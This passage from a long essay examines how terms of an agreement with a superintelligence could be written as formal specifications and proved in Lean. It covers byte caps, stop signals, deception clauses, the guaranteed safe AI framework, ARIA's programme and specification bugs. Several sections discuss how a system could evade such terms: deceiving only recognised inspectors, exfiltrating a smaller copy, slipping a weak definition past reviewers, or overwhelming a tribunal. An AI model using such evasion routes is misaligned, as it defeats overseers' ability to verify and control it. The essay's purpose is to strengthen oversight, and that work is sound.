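    sent(t[i]) ≤ 1,000,000
```

A program can comply with this term by adding the length of each message to a counter before sending it, and refusing any message that would take the counter past a million. The invariant is that the counter is always at least `sent` and at most a million. The formula covers only bytes that pass through the network card, so it misses any data the computer might send by changing the speed of its fans.

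The stop signal fits a standard template. As *Bounded Response* puts it in plain language, whenever one condition holds, another will hold within a set time. Applied to the stop signal, it gives:

```
for every run t and every step i:
    if stop(t[i]), then halted(t[j]) for some j from i to i + N
```

This looks right, but a program could satisfy it by halting for one step and then carrying on. The parties presumably want the system to stay halted:

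```
for every run t, every step i and every step k ≥ i + N:
    if stop(t[i]), then halted(t[k])
```

A program that checks for the signal at least once every 100 steps, and shuts down within 50 steps of finding it, satisfies this term with N = 150. Taken literally, the formula also rules out ever restarting the system. To allow restarts, the parties must add an exception and define what counts as a genuine order to restart.

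Here `stop(s)` means that the signal has reached the processor. If somebody cuts the cable between the button and the processor, pressing the button does nothing, but the program still satisfies the term, so this term is in the table's second group.

Once terms are formulas, software can also check them for conflicts. *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, by Ouaknine and Worrell, studies a language that can express both permanent limits and deadlines, and proves that a procedure can always determine whether any behaviour could satisfy a given formula. Suppose one term requires the system to halt after a stop signal, and another requires it to answer every inspection request within a minute. The two are compatible as long as no request arrives after the signal. If the drafters add the assumption that one does, no behaviour can satisfy both terms and the assumption, and the procedure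 would detect this before anyone signed.

### Where "does not deceive" stalls

The obvious first attempt is to forbid false statements:

```
for every run t, every step i and every sentence p:
    if says(t[i], p), then true(p)
```

To define `true`, the parties would need a model of everything the system might talk about. Even with such a model, the formula would prohibit honest mistakes and allow statements that are true but misleading. Suppose an inspector asks whether any copy of the system exists outside the building. The system made one at noon, but it could satisfy the formula by replying, correctly, that that morning's search found none.

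Belief might work better than truth:

```
    if says(t[i], p), then not believes(t[i], not p)
```

Honest mistakes no longer count as breaches, but `believes` has to be a rule that takes the machine's memory and determines whether the system believes a given sentence. For an old-fashioned program that keeps its facts in a table, the rule could be to look the sentence up in that table. A hostile programmer could then fill the table with falsehoods and have the program act on a second one. The proof would still pass, because it covers only the table that the rule reads. A neural network usually has no such table, only billions of numbers.

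Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, using the example of a chatbot that must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this requires a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when its workings are opaque. They expect similar trouble with a rule that an AI never lies, or always follows human instructions.

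A definition of belief based on behaviour would also need a definition of goals, because the same action can fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. For example, a system that moves money out of a bank may believe that the bank is about to fail, or it may want to make the bank fail.

Neither approach excludes the misleading answer the system gave the inspector, because the system believed every word of it. To exclude it, the treaty term would have to forbid any statement that the system expects to leave the listener with a false belief. The formula would then need a rule for determining what the system expects and a model of how the listener reasons. Each fix has added another concept that nobody can define in terms of the machine's state.

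### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a way to handle terms about effects outside the computer. Their framework, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

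Suppose an AI plans the switching of a power grid. The specification might be that no line ever carries more current than it can bear. The world model would contain the lines, the power stations and the demand for electricity. Nobody can predict demand exactly, so the model might state only that demand will stay between 20 and 50 gigawatts. The verifier would approve a plan only if it is safe for every pattern of demand within that range. The planner can be opaque, since only plans that pass the verifier reach the grid.

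The range is an example of a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* stresses that such a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even though nobody knows what the temperature will be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing a set of things a person might do and requiring safety for all of them.

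The framework has a scale for each of its parts. World models range from level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data, through black-box simulators and causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A byte cap comes close to this, since it holds whatever the outside world sends to the program. For specifications, handwritten rules about limited matters are level 3, and a complete account of everything humans might want is level 7. The verifier's scale runs from no guarantee, through various tests, to a proof short enough for people to read.

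The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.9% after 1,000 steps (about 17 minutes) and about 37% after a million steps (less than 12 days). The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

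They therefore suggest approving the system for a limited period and shutting it down, or moving it to a safe mode, unless it passes verification again. Renewal helps if people correct the model between approvals. Otherwise the small risks from each period add up. They also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge.

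### The dispute over world models

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that the most worrying threats involve biology and human society, and that no adequate symbolic model of either exists. A proof applies to symbols, so applying it to the world requires a faithful model and detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson argues that only a physical simulation of a new virus and a whole human body could predict precisely what the virus would do. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the simulation would have to cover years of simulated time. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because the modeller of a chatbot can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, and so can't know whose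 minds to model.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, makes a similar objection about DNA. He takes Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for DNA synthesis machines that prove each sequence is safe for humans, and compares this to demanding a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks a world model would not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to show that the model matches the world. He thinks it would be better to ask directly what could go wrong.

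Ammann replies to Dickson that safety doesn't require a precise prediction. She argues that one can show a virus won't infect people without knowing how often a patient would cough. One can compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. If no pair would, she concludes that the virus is not virulent. This requires simulating a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful sequences, including some gene therapies, which also have to get into cells.

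This is a much smaller task than Dickson's simulation, but it answers a narrower question. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a person's cells, in which case the sequence would not need a protein to get it inside. A virus that kills crops would also pass the test. And the model of how two proteins interact must be sound, or the test will miss some dangerous pairs.

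In the discussion under Ammann's post, Omohundro replies that the proof need not involve biology. He says that he and Tegmark assume a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by people such as a biosafety board, and did not want a machine to work out which DNA is safe. The proof need only show that the synthesiser makes only sequences on the list, and a simple program can check whether a sequence is listed. The board may make mistakes, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making anything new.

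That reply works for a synthesiser that relies on a list, but not for the more ambitious version in the guaranteed safe AI paper, which Omohundro co-wrote. One of the paper's examples is an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a set bound. The world model in that example is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which Hatfield-Dodds says nobody knows.

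Dalrymple and colleagues offer two general defences. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them. This is a fair answer to the complaint that models are imperfect, though it doesn't make any particular model good enough. The second is that an AI could threaten humanity only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, and if it can do that, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI's model might exist only as numbers in a neural network, and the verifier needs one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable, so they prefer to list what people might do.

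Much therefore depends on whether over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful. If the model of the power grid allowed demand to be anything from 0 to 500 gigawatts, it would be sound, but no plan would pass. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can build models that are both sound and informative, or specify and verify any non-trivial safety property of this kind. Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses the agenda as "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration project. Another commenter asks what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like.

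Ammann concedes part of this. She thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates retreat to such closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but speak of advanced AI in general when they argue that the work is important. The complaint has some force for a treaty with a superintelligence. Keeping a grid stable is valuable, but the parties would also worry about persuasion, which is not on Ammann's list of suitable fields.

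### What became of the programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it to show that advanced AI could do useful work in the physical world through a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets an output through only after verifying it. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

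The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for it. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

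ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems. The original plan was to show that a gatekeeper was a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It assumed that developers might keep the riskiest AI from general use, which ARIA now considers disproved. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, sets out the new plan in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million once meant for specialised AI is going into software tools for modelling and proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers have already verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel.

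The demonstrations have moved from the table's third group toward its first. A firewall specification describes packets and connections, and needs no model of biology or society. This makes success more likely, but a verified firewall would not settle the argument with Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, because they never doubted that people can verify software. The cancelled funding round was the part of the programme best placed to produce the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds wanted.

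Work on world models continues in the programme, which ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research on certifying AI agents in the world and on languages for describing uncertain systems, although several other theory projects have closed. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. The revised thesis still names epidemiology, climate and the economy as subjects for formal modelling, but Ammann expects that proofs for these subjects may have to show that a model is consistent instead of correct. A consistent model of an epidemic doesn't contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about the disease.

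### Weaker terms and what they leave out

Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences suggests a general method for drafters, which is to replace any word that nobody can define with a list, a number or a comparison that a program can test. The term they can prove then differs from the term they wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system is optimising against the stand-in. A more capable system is more likely to find cases where the two differ.

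In the data-centre agreement, a limit on outgoing data could stand in for "make no copies elsewhere". Suppose the system takes up a trillion bytes and the parties let it send ten billion in total, enough for more than a billion words of English. The system could do a lot of useful work within that limit but could not send out its full code. It might still send a much smaller program that behaves in a similar way, or instructions that would help somebody else build a new system. The limit also wouldn't stop a technician from carrying out a copy on a disk.

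For "do not manipulate", Ammann describes a severe restriction that needs no theory of psychology. People ask only questions for which the system can prove that its answer is the only correct one. The system can then give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information, and it can't hide a message in the wording. Few practical questions have a single right answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules would all be acceptable, the choice among them can convey about ten bits, and Ammann would allow a small number of bits as a compromise. A commenter adds that a system could also signal through its response time. This term would rule out ordinary conversation with the system, which may be much of what people wanted it for.

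A treaty could replace part of "do not deceive" with a requirement that compares runs: the system must give the same answer to the same question whether or not a certain input marks the person asking as an inspector. This is a form of noninterference, with the mark as the secret input, and it can be stated without mentioning belief. It rules out one kind of deception, but a system could still comply while telling everyone the same lie, or while giving different answers to inspectors it recognises in another way, such as by the time of day they ask.

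"Act in good faith" can be stated formally only as a list of duties, such as answering inspection requests within a minute, asking for approval before any code change and halting when told to. A program may be able to prove that it keeps all of them. But people promise each other good faith to cover situations that nobody thought of in advance. A system that finds a harmful action the list doesn't rule out can take it and still have a valid proof that it kept the agreement.

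## Writing the specification and checking that it says what was agreed

Once the parties have found terms that formulas can express, somebody has to write the formulas, and everyone else has to check that the formulas mean what the negotiators agreed. A proof checker can't check this, so people who don't read the program still have to read the specification.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

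In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) set out to get Lean to accept a misleading statement. The example was a form of Goldbach's conjecture: every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q, as 20 is the sum of 3 and 17. Karazoupis's version requires that p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n.

In school arithmetic those are the same requirement. But Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, and subtraction between them stops there too, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass for every n:

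```
n = 6:     6 − 6  = 0    passes, and 3 + 3 = 6
n = 8:     6 − 8  = 0    passes, but 3 + 3 ≠ 8
n = 20:    6 − 20 = 0    passes, but 3 + 3 ≠ 20
```

The statement actually means that some pair of odd primes adds up to n or less, which is true but useless. All six kernel checks in the test correctly accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tried the same pair on 999,998 even numbers in exact arithmetic, and its sum equaled the even number only for 6.

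The same mistake would make a byte cap useless. A drafter might write the cap as `1,000,000 − sent ≥ 0` to say that the remaining allowance never goes negative. Lean's natural numbers are never negative, so the formula is true of every program, including one that sends a trillion bytes. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a program would meet a limit on bytes per second whenever its clock read zero seconds.

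Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fails to exclude zero, is a safer mistake, because the statement is false and nobody can prove it. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) calls a specification too strong if it rules out behaviour its author wanted, and too weak if it allows behaviour its author didn't want. Its example of a weak specification requires only that a sorting routine return a list in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring the output to *equal* the input would be too strong, because a routine could then meet the specification only on lists that were already sorted.

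Treaty terms that are too weak are more likely to go uncorrected than terms that are too strong. A system that can't prove it complies with a term has good reason to object. When a term is too weak, the system can still prove compliance, and only the other party loses, though it may never find out.

### How much there is to read

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a two-line statement is right. But the statement's meaning depends on the definitions of its terms, which depend on further definitions. Xena reports that in November 2026 a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib did not yet define some of the concepts involved.

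The company Axiom had recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imported over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contained the definitions that mattered. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, since a garbled definition would probably have made the statement false and the proof impossible. A proof does not give this assurance for a treaty term, because a garbled term may be easier to prove than the real one.

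OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who heard that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume it did.

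*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) reports a similar gap in a collaborative effort to prove results about fast multiplication. The platform marked five of the ten projects as proved, but only three had proved the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers.

Mickus and Petkevičius also show how to limit what people must read. They define a statement's *closure* as the statement plus all the definitions it relies on, down to a library that everyone trusts. People must audit the closure, but they can ignore the lemmas inside a finished proof, because a strange lemma can't change what the final statement means.

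The closure can be small even when the proof is very long. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge published in November 2026 is 17 million lines long, but the statement it proves takes only two lines. The statement is that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part of the input is ½. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before there was any proof.

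The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why the community accepted the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Volunteers put it in a file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. If somebody had redefined the zeta function in one of those files, the meaning of the statement would have changed even though its text stayed the same.

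Even those two lines needed correcting. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Loeffler's first version did not exclude the point 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. By luck, the assigned value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

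### The argument doesn't have to match

Someone who uses Lean to check a written proof wants the formal version to state the same theorem and follow the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the formal version may follow a different argument. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but that product equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and returned a valid proof.

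Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but object that it doesn't verify the paper's reasoning.

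Mathematicians care how a statement is proved because they want to learn from the reasoning, but the parties to a treaty only need to know that the program complies. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel likewise treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (determining whether any given program will ever stop), so no machine can faithfully translate every text into a formal specification. People can still settle the meaning of one short treaty term, but they have to resolve its ambiguities themselves.

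### Mistakes in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, each of which has to keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that coordinate the servers, which are notoriously hard to get right. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

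The proofs worked where they applied, and the remaining bugs came from people's assumptions. For example, the proof of a system called Chapar assumed a network that never loses or repeats messages, but the program used a connection that can do both.

One of the specification bugs was in a system called IronFleet. Its servers discarded duplicate requests, so that a request that arrived twice, such as a bank transfer, would take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification had never required the feature. The developers agreed that the specification didn't cover duplicates, but they didn't consider this a mistake. The specification required "linearizability", a standard term in the field, which they understood not to include handling duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users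 would expect it to. A treaty could easily fail in the same way, with both sides agreeing on a technical word and later discovering that they had meant different things.

The other specification bug was a check that could never fail. Chapar's developers wanted to confirm that anybody who could see a post about a photo could also see the photo. They mistakenly checked that the post wasn't blank, and the program ran this check only if the post said "Uploaded".

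Goldweber and colleagues later found ten specification bugs in six other verified systems. They also mention that a verified program for handling money on a blockchain let people spend the same money twice because part of its specification was vacuous.

### Who should write it

Human drafters know what they meant, or can ask the negotiators. Some researchers already divide the work this way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and the human author checked the main definitions and statements. But experts in verification wrote many of the faulty specifications above, and few negotiators can read formal logic, so they would depend on their staff. Software can help by showing each part of a formula beside the words it stands for, as *PaperFormalizer* (2026) does for the assumptions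 in research papers. This makes it easy to confirm what the formula contains, but a missing condition is harder to notice.

The superintelligence would probably be the most skilled at drafting the specification. AI is already good at this work. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared 494 AI-written Lean statements with the 20 papers they came from and judged 473 faithful. *Specula* (2026) used AI-written specifications of 48 software systems to find 249 bugs, 207 of them new.

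However, Lean had accepted the code for all 21 unfaithful statements. At that error rate, an agreement with twelve terms would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. This assumes errors are independent, which they probably aren't, since 13 of the 20 papers had none. Those errors were honest mistakes, but a hostile system would need only one weak definition, which it could put where reviewers were least likely to look. If the prover wrote the specification, people would have to trust it again.

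Economists have studied a similar problem with human contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that a party who knows about a gap in a contract may keep quiet, because mentioning it would reveal information that makes the contract less valuable to them. A superintelligence would probably know about more gaps in the specification than anyone else.

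Rival AIs, or weaker ones that people understand better, could review the draft. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test of two such judges. In 17.9% of the cases where Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that Lean code formalised a claim, the Lean statement was weaker than the original. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the correct formalisations. The parties to a treaty could accept a reviewer like GPT-6 Sol, because its errors only send good drafts back to people for another look. But a superintelligence trying to fool its reviewers might fool all of them at once.

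AIs are more useful for finding faults in a draft specification than for approving it. If an AI finds a behaviour that the formula allows but the parties meant to forbid, they can examine that behaviour themselves, whereas they would have to trust the AI's judgement if it said the draft was sound. Even the superintelligence could help find faults, although the parties shouldn't be reassured if it finds none.

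A public body could also maintain the definitions, much as Mathlib's maintainers do for mathematics. It could define "byte", "send" and "halt" before any system had a stake in the wording, and change them only after public notice and a vote. The body would be slow, and governments would fight over its membership. A system that failed to get a weak definition into the first version could lobby for one later. Changing a shared definition would change every agreement that used it, so each agreement should name the version it relies on. Artificial Wasteland mentions that a shorter edition of the Riemann proof uses a different version of Mathlib from the original, and that Sutherland found differences in some of the lower-level definitions.

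The safest arrangement is probably for a public body to control the vocabulary, human drafters to write the formulas, and every available AI to look for faults in them.

### A drafting procedure

Drafters should start with a small vocabulary in which every word has a definition based on the machine's state, and should build all the agreement's terms from it. This keeps the closure (the full set of definitions the terms depend on) short. Several agreements could also share the parts that take a lot of work, such as the description of a processor that made up most of Appel's specification.

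Next, people who did not write the definitions should audit every one, especially for edge cases such as zero, an empty message, or the first and last steps of a run. It also helps to delete each clause in turn and see what changes, as Artificial Wasteland does with the Riemann hypothesis. Without the clause excluding negative even numbers, for instance, −2 would be a counterexample.

Drafters should then collect sample behaviours and agree, before looking at the formula, whether each should pass or fail. Suppose the term is that the system answers every inspection request within a minute, and each request has a number. With N as the number of steps in a minute, a first draft might be:

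```
for every run t, every step i and every number k:
    if request(t[i], k), then reply(t[j], k) for some j from i to i + N
```

Here `reply(s, k)` means that the system sends a message marked k. The samples reveal three problems:

| Behaviour | What the parties want | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| A full answer arrives after 30 seconds | Pass | Pass |
| No answer arrives | Fail | Fail |
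| A blank message marked k arrives after 30 seconds | Fail | Pass |
| Two requests share a number and get one answer | Fail | Pass |
| A stop signal halts the system before it can answer | Pass | Fail |

The blank message is the same problem as the empty list in the sorting example. To exclude it, the drafters could let inspectors ask only for a predefined set of items, such as the number of bytes sent so far, and require the reply to contain the correct value. They could also require a new number for each request and add an exception for a system that has halted.

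Goldweber and colleagues turn samples like these into small proofs about the specification. A single proof can cover a range of behaviours, such as every possible blank reply. Randomly generated tests take less work than proofs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 post by Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that such tests showed that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation required too little. Feng and Sergey warn against leaving specifications to language models without a reliable way to validate them.

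Once the system has delivered a proof, the parties can test the specification again. Goldweber and colleagues' software makes small changes to the specification, discards those that only weaken it, and checks whether the old proof still passes. If it does, the program does something that the original specification didn't require, and people can consider whether they meant to require it. Fonseca and colleagues' tool disables pieces of the program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes without the code that answers inspectors, the specification doesn't require answers. People have to judge the results of both tests, but they don't have to understand the whole program.

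For important terms, two teams should write separate formulas from the same agreed wording, without consulting each other. Somebody then has to prove that the two are equivalent:

```
for every run t:
    draft_A(t) if and only if draft_B(t)
```

The superintelligence can supply this proof, since the checker will test it. If the drafts aren't equivalent, one allows a run that the other forbids, and the parties can decide what they want in that case. Equivalent drafts don't have to look alike. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which uses 227 statements from university textbooks to test AI translation into Lean, notes that one statement may have several faithful formal versions. But two teams can make the same mistake, particularly if they share a vocabulary. If both used Lean's subtraction for the byte cap, their drafts could be equivalent but worthless.

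Sometimes the mistake is in the words. Of the 227 textbook statements, *Beyond Compilation* flags 18 that were false as written or had lost their context. The agreement therefore needs to say which prevails when the words and the formula conflict. If the formula prevails, everyone can predict the outcome, but the system can exploit any drafting mistake. If the words prevail, people can correct the mistake, but a valid proof no longer settles whether the program complies.

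A compromise is to require programs to satisfy both the formula and the words. A program may run only if it has a proof that it meets the formula, and if a tribunal finds that it does something the words forbid, the program must stop until the parties amend the formula. However, a party acting in bad faith could keep interrupting the system by disputing the words.

### Law written as code

Programmers who turn legislation into software face similar problems. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language for laws that amount to calculations, such as tax rules. Each piece of code corresponds to a paragraph of the law, so that lawyers can compare the two.

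The main difficulty is that laws usually state a general rule and then modify it, so a reader who stops too early can get the wrong answer. Suppose a married couple in the United States sell their home at a gain of $400,000. One paragraph of the tax code exempts the gain if they have lived there long enough. A later one caps the exemption at $250,000, leaving $150,000 taxable. A third raises the cap to $500,000 for couples who meet certain conditions, which makes all of the gain exempt again. A fourth cancels the exemption if they used it on another home in the previous two years. Catala is based on a logic in which a general rule applies unless an exception does, and some exceptions take priority over others. Treaty drafters could use the same pattern for a term such as the ban on restarting after a stop signal.

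Writing the code also forces people to settle details that the law leaves vague. Catala counts durations in days, so the programmer has to specify what "two years" means. When Merigoux and colleagues translated the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official software. They aim to translate only laws with well-defined categories that call for little human judgement, which leaves out much of what an agreement with a superintelligence would have to cover.

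### Terms left open on purpose

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human contracts are almost always incomplete. Under a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the buyer doesn't expect to pay if the peas are rotten, and the seller doesn't expect to deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, though neither term is written down. Courts and customs supply such terms, but a proof checker tests a program only against the written specification. If the specification contained only the contract's written terms, a program that delivered rotten peas on Tuesday would comply.

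The parties may leave some gaps in the specification deliberately. They may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or want a judge with better information to decide later. They may also leave out terms they could have written, because an exact rule about one thing can encourage bad behaviour in another. For example, a strict byte cap might lead a system to send fewer but more manipulative messages, whereas a judge applying a vaguer duty could consider both the number of messages and their content.

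A formula can make room for later judgement by requiring the system to ask:

```
for every run t, every step i and every action a:
    if does(t[i], a), then listed(a) or approved(t[i], a)
```

Here `listed` means the action is on a list the parties accepted in advance, and `approved` means the system holds a signed approval from a tribunal. The tribunal can apply words like "harm" and "good faith" that nobody knows how to formalise, while the proof covers only the duty to get its approval. This works only if the tribunal understands what it is approving. A superintelligence could overwhelm it with requests or persuade it to approve something harmful.

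*Treaty-Following AI* proposes leaving the whole treaty in ordinary language. A state's AI agents would obey their instructions unless that would breach the text of a designated treaty. They would interpret the text under the rules states already use, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or under special rules backed by an arbitral body. An agent that did this well could apply "good faith" to a situation nobody had foreseen.

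But the guarantee would then depend on how the agent interprets the treaty and whether it acts on that interpretation. With a superintelligence, people would again have to trust a mind they can't read. They may have to accept this for terms that depend on judgement, with arbitrators to settle disputes. They have more reason to insist on a formula and a proof where a breach couldn't be undone, such as the system sending a copy of itself out of the data centre.

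## Getting a proof when the system is a neural network

Once the parties trust a formula, the system has to supply a proof that its program satisfies the formula. People who doubt this is possible often cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result on what anyone can determine about programs in general.

### Whether a proof exists

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. Take any such property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The byte cap shows why. Let P be any program, and put it inside a larger one:

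```
run P, discarding anything it tries to send
then send 1,000,001 bytes
```

The larger program exceeds a cap of a million bytes if and only if P eventually stops. A procedure that could decide whether any given program exceeds the cap would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

A treaty doesn't need such a procedure, because the receiver only has to recognise some safe programs and can reject the rest. The author can also design a program to be easy to prove safe, like the one that counts its bytes before sending them. Rice's theorem matters more when the parties start with an existing program and want to know whether it is safe, which is usually the case with a trained neural network.

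Even then, the main obstacle is the amount of computation, not the theorem. A *neural network* is a long calculation in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by stored *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple function. For an input of fixed length, it stops after a fixed number of steps, so anyone with unlimited time could try every input. But *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists.

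Gödel's completeness theorem alone doesn't establish Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that an attacker can violate any safety property that has no proof. The theorem guarantees that a statement that can't be proved from the axioms is false in some *model* of them, meaning a mathematical structure that satisfies them. But the axioms of arithmetic have models with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, a program could violate the safety property only at a step numbered by one of these extras. No real machine ever reaches that step, so the lack of a proof wouldn't help an attacker.

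The argument works for real computers only because they are finite, and even then the proof may be an impossibly long list of states. A usable proof needs a shortcut, such as an invariant, but a safe program may not have a short proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro's better reason for rejecting a system without a proof is that an adversary can fake weaker kinds of evidence. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the rejected system was dangerous. If short proofs are rare for the most useful systems, people will be under pressure to run some of those systems without proofs.

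### How cheap proofs have become

Long formal proofs used to take years of skilled labour. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In January 2026 an AI-assisted project wrote 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. In March AI produced a 500,000-line proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions.

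Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, producing about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output. The only mathematical help from people was an occasional instruction about what to do next. Anthropic announced the result in September.

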